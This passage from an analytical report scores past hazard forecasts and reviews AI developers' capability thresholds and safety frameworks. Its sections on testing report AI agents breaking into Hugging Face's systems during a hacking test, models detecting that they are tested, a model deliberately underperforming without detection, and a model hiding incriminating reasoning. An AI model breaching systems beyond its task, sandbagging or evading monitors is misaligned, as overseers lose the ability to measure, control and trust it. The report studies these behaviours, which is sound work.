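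| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023 | AI models such as LLaMA will not cause a wave of political misinformation | None by the end of 2024 | The same | Event: about right, as an all-clear for 2024; **open** for later models |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Two models defeated a hardened test network unaided in 2026; known criminal attacks used familiar weaknesses | Safeguards on released models; faster software repairs | Ability: looks too low. Event: **open** |
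| Five Eyes, June 2026, and NCSC, November 2026 | AI could transform hacking within months; AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years | A rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 | The same | Event and size: **open** |

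## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists 42 of the forecasts in date order, with a score for each claim. A dash means the forecasters made no definite claim of that type, and "open" means the deadline has not passed. The table includes the 1974 warning about CFCs but leaves out the audits of environmental statements and drug approvals, which cover hundreds of forecasts with different outcomes.

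| Year | Forecast | Ability | Event | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Food and Drug Administration: irradiated food might harm consumers | Too high | – | – | Later reviews found it safe |
| 1971 | Department of Agriculture: corn blight will return and destroy much of the harvest | – | About right | Too high | It returned but did far less damage |
| 1974 | Chemists: CFCs could destroy ozone | About right | About right | Mixed | Ozone fell; a treaty limited the loss |
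| 1974 | Berg's committee: engineered plasmids might spread resistance or toxins | About right | – | – | Natural plasmids spread resistance |
| 1974 | Berg's committee: bacteria carrying tumour virus DNA might spread cancer | Too high | – | – | Live bacteria did not infect mice |
| 1975 | Asilomar participants: some experiments are too risky for existing laboratories | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Laboratories waited for strict containment |
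| 1975 | Rasmussen's team: one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with few early deaths and modest costs | About right | Not scored | Mixed | One American melt; Fukushima cost far more |
| 1976 | Flu experts: a swine flu epidemic next winter | Not scored | Too high | Not scored | No epidemic |
| 1977 | Office of Technology Assessment: saccharin is a potential cause of human cancer | Too high | – | – | The rat tumours do not carry over to people |
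| Mid-1980s | NASA managers: one Shuttle loss per 100,000 flights | – | Too low | – | Two in 135 |
| 1985 | Office of Technology Assessment: catastrophic rig accidents | About right | Not scored | – | *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 |
| 1986 | NASA engineers: roughly one Shuttle loss per 100 flights | – | About right | – | One in the 110 flights after *Challenger* |
| 1988 | Office of Technology Assessment: missile defence software could fail in its first battle | Not scored | Not scored | – | Nobody built the system |
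| 1988 | Office of Technology Assessment: small field tests will cause no widespread problem | – | About right | – | None known |
| 1988 | Office of Technology Assessment: Bt crops could breed resistant insects | About right | – | – | Several pests evolved resistance |
| 1990 | Office of Technology Assessment: more large oil spills, with poor recovery | – | About right | About right | Skimmers recovered under 4% in 2010 |
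| 1991 | National Research Council: computers are insecure and break-ins will increase | About right | About right | – | Worms, theft and ransomware |
| 1991, 2012 | Schwartau and Panetta: an electronic or cyber Pearl Harbor | About right | Not scored | Not scored | None by the end of 2025 |
| 1993 | Office of Technology Assessment: an anthrax attack could kill up to 3 million | – | – | Not scored | No attack on that scale |
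| 1995 | Metcalfe: the internet will collapse in 1996 | – | Too high | Too high | Outages at single companies |
| 1997 | President's commission: growing capability, but no imminent attack | About right | About right | – | No crippling attack followed |
| 1998 | Wakefield and colleagues: the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism | Too high | – | – | Large studies found no link |
| 1998 | L0pht: seven people could disable the American internet | Mixed | – | – | Partial failures lasting hours |
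| 1998 | Yardeni: Y2K will probably cause a severe recession | – | Too high | Too high | Growth continued |
| 1998–99 | GAO and Senate committee: serious Y2K disruption without faster repairs | About right | Mixed | Not scored | Mostly minor failures after repairs |
| 1998–99 | Forecasters: 2 to 3% of embedded chips will fail | About right | Too high | Too high | About 0.001% |
| Late 1990s | Some organisations: Y2K will cut power across regions | Not scored | Too high | Too high | No such failure |
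| 1999 | GAO and advisory panel: small terrorist attacks are likelier than mass casualties | Not scored | About right | About right | The 2001 anthrax letters killed five |
| 1999 | Anderson: small organisations face little direct Y2K risk | – | About right | About right | No known widespread harm |
| 1999 | Koskinen and Commerce Department: main networks will cope with Y2K | – | About right | About right | They did |
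| 2005 | Lugar survey: one chance in three of a major biological attack in ten years | – | Not scored | – | None known |
| 2008 | Graham and Talent's commission: terrorists will probably use a weapon of mass destruction by 2013 | – | Not scored | – | None, unless harmless ricin letters count |
| 2019 | OpenAI: people could misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | About right | Too high | – | No strong evidence of misuse |
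| 2022 | Tournament participants: AI is unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 | Too low | – | – | Two companies' systems did |
| 2023 | Kapoor and Narayanan: no wave of AI political misinformation | – | About right | – | None by the end of 2024 |
| 2024 | World Economic Forum: AI-aided falsehoods could destabilise societies | About right | Too high | Too high | No known effect on an election result in 2024 |
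| 2024 | AI researchers: AI will solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054 | Too low | – | – | Solved in September 2026 |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute respondents: a top virology score after 2030 | Too low | – | – | Reached by April 2025 |
| 2025 | Forecasters of the Active Site trial: 27% of beginners with AI will succeed | Too high | – | – | 5.2% did |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute experts: 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 | – | Open | – | – |
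| 2025 | NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Too low | Open | – | Two models defeated a hardened test network |
| 2026 | Five Eyes and NCSC: AI will soon transform hacking | – | Open | Open | AI-assisted attacks are rising |

The 42 forecasts contain 75 claims:

| Score | Ability | Event | Size | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| About right | 12 | 11 | 4 | 27 |
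| Too low | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not scored or open | 5 | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Total | 27 | 30 | 18 | 75 |

These counts come from a chosen set of forecasts, so they are not rates for hazard forecasts in general. Adding the 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume could raise the number of "too low" scores from 5 to 19, if experts had denied the danger in each. The scores also overlap, because three of the seven event claims that were too high concern Y2K and are closer to one error than to three.

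The 11 event claims that were about right make warnings look more accurate than they were. Five of them were all-clears, and the 1999 forecast about terrorism was partly an all-clear. The other five were plain warnings that came true, compared with seven that were too high.

### A stake can push either way

The idea that people with a stake in a technology understate its risk fits NASA's managers better than anyone else in the table. Rasmussen's team, whose sponsor had promoted nuclear power, underestimated the cost of a meltdown but reported a higher chance of one than most of the field expected. Berg's committee and OpenAI each overstated part of the danger of their own work. Metcalfe forecast the collapse of computer networking, which he had helped invent. AI researchers underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics, but they had no obvious reason to play that down.

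The table probably understates the bias, because a company that thinks its product is safe usually just sells it and publishes no dated estimate.

A stake in the remedy, or in a rival product, gives people the opposite incentive, to overstate the hazard. A company selling Y2K services sponsored one of the more alarming studies. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned to convince the public that his competitors' alternating current was deadly. AI companies have mixed incentives, since claims that their systems are very powerful attract both investors and regulators. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders expected something in six months, a reader would have done well to assume it would take six to 18 months.

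The national Y2K coordinators are an exception to both versions. They had a reason to calm people, but their forecasts were nearly always better than outsiders'.

### Sudden collapse and slow damage

Metcalfe, Yardeni and the organisations that expected regional blackouts all forecast that a whole network or economy would fail at once, and all overestimated the danger. Warnings about insecure computers, resistant insects and ozone loss, which concerned damage that builds up or spreads, were much more accurate.

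This pattern has serious exceptions. *Challenger*, *Deepwater Horizon* and Fukushima were sudden disasters. Conversely, cancer from saccharin, harm from irradiated food and autism from a vaccine would all have been gradual and widespread, but none appeared. The predicted flood of political deepfakes did not appear either.

How fast the harm arrives is therefore a poor guide. The failed forecasts of collapse, like the warnings that hackers would paralyze the country, would have come true only if many separate systems had broken together and stayed broken. A disaster on a Shuttle or an oil well takes only one failure that nobody can fix in time. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three forecasts, two of them about Y2K.

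### What becomes possible, when, and who uses it

Leaving out mixed and unscored claims, 12 of 21 ability claims (57%) and 11 of 19 event claims (58%) were about right. These raw counts don't show that experts foresee an ability more easily than its use, which might seem harder to predict because it also depends on motives and practical obstacles.

AI accounts for much of this. Outside AI, 10 of 14 ability claims were about right, compared with two of seven for AI. The two correct AI claims, about GPT-2 and deepfakes, described things models could already do. The four that were too low were all about how soon an ability would arrive: an Olympiad gold medal, a famous mathematical proof, a virology score and automated hacking. Most of the older claims that were right also described existing weaknesses that somebody could demonstrate, such as unprotected computers.

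Studies of ordinary technology forecasts find a similar split. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. It also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. *Futurism's Track Record*, a less formal reading of old predictions, gives the impression that futurists judged feasibility fairly well but often expected things too soon, and showed little ability to predict social consequences. The recent run of AI forecasts that put progress too late is therefore unusual.

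Forecasters predicted some AI scores accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

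A high test score early on also doesn't mean that people will use the capability early, as the contrast between the virology test and the Active Site trial showed. Hacking may be different because the whole task happens on a computer, so doing well on a test is closer to doing the real task.

### Vague forecasts and numerical ones

Vague forecasts go unscored, but adding a number does not always prevent this. Five of the ten unscored event claims in the table came with a probability or an official equivalent. Metcalfe gave no probability, yet everyone could see he was wrong because he had named an event and a year.

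Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that could show how well people predict events ten or more years ahead, and found most of them hard to use. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was too high, since the actual figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 couldn't be checked in the same way because nobody had said what would count as one. Few forecasters said how confident they were, which also makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but very overconfident if they claimed 90%.

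Numbers can also create false precision. Yudkowsky, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, cites a survey that asked 352 AI researchers almost the same thing in two ways. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave 121 years. These answers can't both reflect a settled view of the future.

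### Who chooses the cases

Critics of precaution collect false alarms, including those in the books from which Hansen and Tickner drew their 88 cases, while its defenders collect missed alarms. Arguments about whether experts anticipate new technologies have the same selection problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, both used a few famous failed forecasts to argue that confident denials deserve little trust. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and ran the first one in 1942. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew in 1903.

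Michael Aird agreed with much of their conclusion but, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, found the cases less clear than they look. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he knew. Wright himself recounted his remark in 1908, but he had made it privately, perhaps only out of frustration. When asked what "remote possibility" meant, Fermi said ten percent, which may not have been a bad forecast. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

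Yudkowsky also cited Hiroshima, which surprised most of the world. Aird replied that wartime secrecy explains much of the surprise, and that several governments knew such a bomb was possible.

Aird's main objection is that someone looking for failed forecasts will find a few whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. If experts had made 10,000 technology forecasts and 99% were correct, there would still be 100 failures to choose from. But selected cases can still set a minimum for how often experts are surprised. If flight and nuclear fission are among the 100 most important technologies, and both surprised nearly all experts, then at least 2% of those technologies did. Ord needed little more than that, since he argued only that nobody should bet their life on a confident denial.

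Scores for futurists depend just as heavily on who is chosen and who grades them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of non-fiction predictions by three science fiction writers, most of which looked at least 30 years ahead. *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower scores, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. An entrepreneur had credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions, but Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Luu found that accurate predictors knew their field deeply, but admits choosing them from memory.

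AI forecasts now have rival collections too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" predictions and finds that one of the five settled so far came true, while Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has categories for false and open predictions but none for correct ones, so any success rate calculated from it would be zero.

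No collection of historical cases can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone in that civilisation. Historians in the 900 or so that survive will all find a record free of such disasters, and so would historians in the 500 or so survivors if the chance were 50%. The absence of human extinction from history is therefore almost no evidence that extinction is unlikely. This argument does not apply to a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could record it. The absence of any technological accident on that scale is evidence that such accidents are unlikely, but only for technologies people have already built.

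### Wider studies of technology forecasts

A few studies have graded large sets of forecasts, not just the famous ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and reviews earlier work. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) covers 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967.

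| Study | Years ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | Under 50% |
| A study of 18 mental health forecasts | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 | 76% |

The 14% and 76% figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if it missed the date by no more than 30% of its time horizon, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system, even an experimental one, existed anywhere by 2020. They also gave partial credit, removed the forecasters' hedges and left out vague claims. Their method tests whether a technology arrives, which is easier to predict than when it arrives.

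In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical equipment, with average accuracy scores of 0.87 and 0.65. Albright also found that forecasts about computers and communications did better, and suggested that steady trends in cost and performance had made these fields predictable. AI seems to belong in this group, but such trends help only if forecasters interpret them correctly.

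Forecasts don't always become less accurate over longer horizons. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports no such decline for forecasts at Open Philanthropy. But easy questions can hide the effect of a longer horizon, and Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises rarely allow the comparison with a simple method that would show how hard the questions were.

Few of these studies provide much evidence about hazards. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they scored forecasts on whether a weapon was ready, not whether anyone used it. They also had no count of technologies that arrived without a forecast, which they call a profound limitation. Forecasts of rare or preventable accidents are harder to check than forecasts of products, which anyone can check when the product appears.

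### Whether AI fits the precedents

One argument for treating AI differently is that its own experts are worried. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists checked and explained why it wouldn't. Many leading AI researchers give no such assurance. But insiders also raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. Their concern was a good reason to investigate but didn't prove the danger, and later evidence showed that most of the experiments were safe.

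Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than novelists' casual guesses, because they draw on expert surveys and on detailed arguments that people have tried to refute. This work probably improves forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Participants in the 2022 tournament debated one another at length and still gave very low odds to the progress AI later made in mathematics.

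Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, take the opposite view to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. They expect AI's effects to depend on how people and institutions adopt it, as with earlier general technologies, though they stress that "normal" does not mean predictable. The modest economic change so far fits their view. Fast progress on tests does not refute it, because they distinguish what a model can do from what society does with it.

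The best reason to doubt that the precedents apply to AI is that an AI agent can act on its own. In the computer and terrorism cases, harm stayed small partly because few people had both the skill and the motive to cause more. An AI system that pursues a goal of its own could have both. Computer worms and microbes also spread without instructions, but they cannot plan a way around a new obstacle. The uninstructed break-ins by AI models in 2026 are an early sign of AI agents acting on their own, though they did limited damage.

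The choice of comparison matters as much for AI agents as it did for engineered crops. Biologists could count how many genes had changed in a crop, but nobody has a similar measure of how far an AI agent differs from earlier software. The precedents are therefore more useful for forecasts about people misusing AI, where motives and practical obstacles still apply, than for forecasts about AI acting against everyone's wishes.

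## How AI capability thresholds have worked so far

Anthropic published the first AI safety policy built on capability thresholds in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. A developer that writes a threshold is forecasting that a model with a certain ability could do severe harm without added safeguards. When the developer later announces that a model has reached the threshold, it is making a claim about the model's ability, which outsiders can sometimes check.

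### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's policy, sets out the steps in the most detail. For hacking they work roughly like this:

1. Analysts describe the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, such as criminals using it to attack a power grid.
2. They define a "critical capability level", the smallest set of abilities a model would need for this.
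3. They test the model, giving it the extra tools and computing time that an attacker might add.
4. They set an alert threshold below the critical level. The gap is a margin, meant to be wide enough that no model passes the critical level before the next full assessment.
5. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. A model at the critical level needs stronger protection against theft. Before outside release it also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

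The margin must be wider when AI improves faster. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a test score of 70%. If scores rise by 10 points between assessments, an alert at 60% is just early enough, but if they rise by 40 points, the alert must come at 30%. Large jumps happen, for example between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network.

In the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking, as its predecessor had, but did not give enough help to reach the critical level. The model is therefore in the margin between the two.

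The other two leading policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI uses two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical models. The table lists some of the three companies' main thresholds.

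| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps people with few or moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
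| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer for an assistant | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Most of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "severe", so a test score alone can't determine whether a model meets them. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine this. Its definition of doubled progress is more exact. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, total progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

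### Starting from an acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a capability threshold should follow from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may become. The developer first sets this limit, then models the steps from the AI system to the harm. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which, according to the model, the risk would pass the limit. The developer can also use the model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

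An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. It estimates that people make two serious attempts a year and that one successful attempt in ten would start an epidemic:

2 × (rise in success rate) × 0.1 = 0.001, so the success rate may rise by 0.005, or half a percentage point

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. With 20 attempts a year the permitted rise is 0.05 points, and with one attempt every five years it is 5 points. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten. Even if they did, a trial the size of Active Site's could not detect a rise of half a point.

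Developers rarely set numerical limits on risk, mainly because the risk from AI is hard to estimate. American aviation rules can limit catastrophic failure conditions to one per billion flight-hours because aircraft engineers have long records of how parts fail. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, and warn that a numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The NASA managers' estimate for the Shuttle illustrates that danger.

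Setting a risk threshold also requires a company to state how many deaths it would accept in return for the benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that choice. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. OpenAI has published only part of a risk threshold, because it defines how large a severe harm is but gives no maximum probability.

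### The thresholds that models have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes virology tasks, experts' attempts to obtain dangerous help, and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. In those trials, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month let the company release a model if it was clearly far from the threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic released the model under the second condition, adding filters that block conversations about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

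That July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already begun strengthening its safeguards in June because its models were approaching the High level.

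OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and turned an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system into full control of the machine.

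OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and added monitoring of all the model's tool use. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work to repair security weaknesses.

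The safeguards sometimes fail. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals. OpenAI therefore adds separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

The threshold delayed Astra by weeks, and OpenAI designed much of the response after it had the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the company had not worked out what it would do at the Critical level. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical.

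Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and published a review of its report by the evaluator METR. Nothing since then suggests that Opus 4 could automate that research.

Most of the other declarations can't be scored as right or wrong. "We cannot rule it out" describes a company's uncertainty, and later evidence rarely contradicts it. The biology thresholds also compare a world with the model to one without it, and nobody can observe both. Developers added safeguards before release, which may have prevented harm that would otherwise have occurred. The Critical rating is easier to check because it describes things a model does on a computer. The UK institute's tests, run with safeguards off, support the rating for both Astra models, but they covered only a browser, an operating system and one simulated network, which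 is a small sample of the "many" hardened systems the rating refers to.

### How the tests go wrong

A test can raise a false alarm when it measures knowledge but the threshold is about practical ability. Judging by the Active Site trial, a developer would probably have been wrong to treat o3's virology score as proof of danger from beginners. Leaked answers can also inflate a score, which is why OpenAI replaced ExploitBench.

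A missed alarm is likely when testers put in less effort than an attacker would. A model with a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt will fail a single trial 95% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Google DeepMind recognises this problem and tries to be cautious in its tests. It makes an exception when testing whether a model can speed up AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at that than Google.

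The most serious known miss occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include this test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had published no estimate for that model beforehand, so this section gives no verdict on the case. But it shows that a developer can misjudge a model badly enough to make testing it dangerous.

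Models can also detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I think you're testing me." A model that detects a test could hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. Testers had pushed it to evade the monitors, so this is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. Still, it makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be. A high score is harder to fake, because a model that breaks out of a browser has demonstrated that ability.

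The same doubt applies to tests of behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of them, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but it may also have recognised some of the traps. It is harder to tell which because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

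### Thresholds that developers moved

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address the problem through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The evidence is mixed, with the 2024 elections giving some support to OpenAI and later experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' opinions giving some to its critics. Google DeepMind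 still has an exploratory threshold for manipulation.

A month later, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that its weapons threshold required. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

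Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, with version 3.0. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe.

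The new version also raised the threshold for AI research considerably, from automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher to automating that of the entire research staff, though a separate threshold now covers sabotage by AI systems. In return for the looser promises, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how others react. That seems fair, but the change makes the threshold a weaker promise. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. One company's missed alarm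 could therefore lead the others to lower their standards.

Google DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if analysts decide that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company raise the threshold every time a model reaches it. Outsiders usually can't see enough of the evidence to tell whether the test was too easy. Some other changes have made the framework stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the April 2026 version starts tracking some risks at a lower level and raises the security standard for misuse.

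In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework because the risks of developing and testing models inside the company had grown. The day before, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no large training run should continue without structured safety documents, and called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under this approach, a developer has to argue that a model is safe even if no test has shown it to be dangerous.

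### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can fine them. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow the code define risk levels at least partly by what a model can do, include a safety margin, and report serious incidents.

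The code also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a few months before the code appeared. OpenAI lists this risk again in a separate document that explains how the company meets European and Californian rules.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. They must explain any important change to it within 30 days and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is scheduled to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

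None of the three laws sets the capability level at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a high threshold, and it can later raise that threshold if it publishes its reasons. The law therefore mainly prevents quiet changes like those critics have found in earlier policies.

### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
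|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons | No known weapon; a trial that summer found no clear practical gain for beginners with AI | Filters and stronger security | Ability: cannot be scored, though the trial suggests it was too high for beginners. Event and size: no claim |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | The same | Refusals, monitoring and account checks | The same |
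| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 cannot automate AI research to the level of the threshold | Nothing since suggests that it could | None that affected the result | Ability: about right, as an all-clear |
| Google, early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the critical level for hacking | No known severe attack with its help | Continued safeguards | Ability: cannot be scored, because the level depends on expected harm |
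| OpenAI, September and November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can attack many hardened systems without human guidance | Both defeated the UK institute's hardest network in every completed run, with safeguards off | Delayed release, limited access and monitoring | Ability: about right, on a small number of targets. Event and size: no claim |

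## Where the record suggests a threshold should sit

Most of today's thresholds are loosely worded. A more exact way to place one is to compare the costs of the two possible errors.

Let F be the cost of a needless precaution, such as delaying a harmless model. Let M be the cost of missing a real hazard, over and above what the precaution would have cost. If the hazard is real with probability p, acting wastes F only when there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

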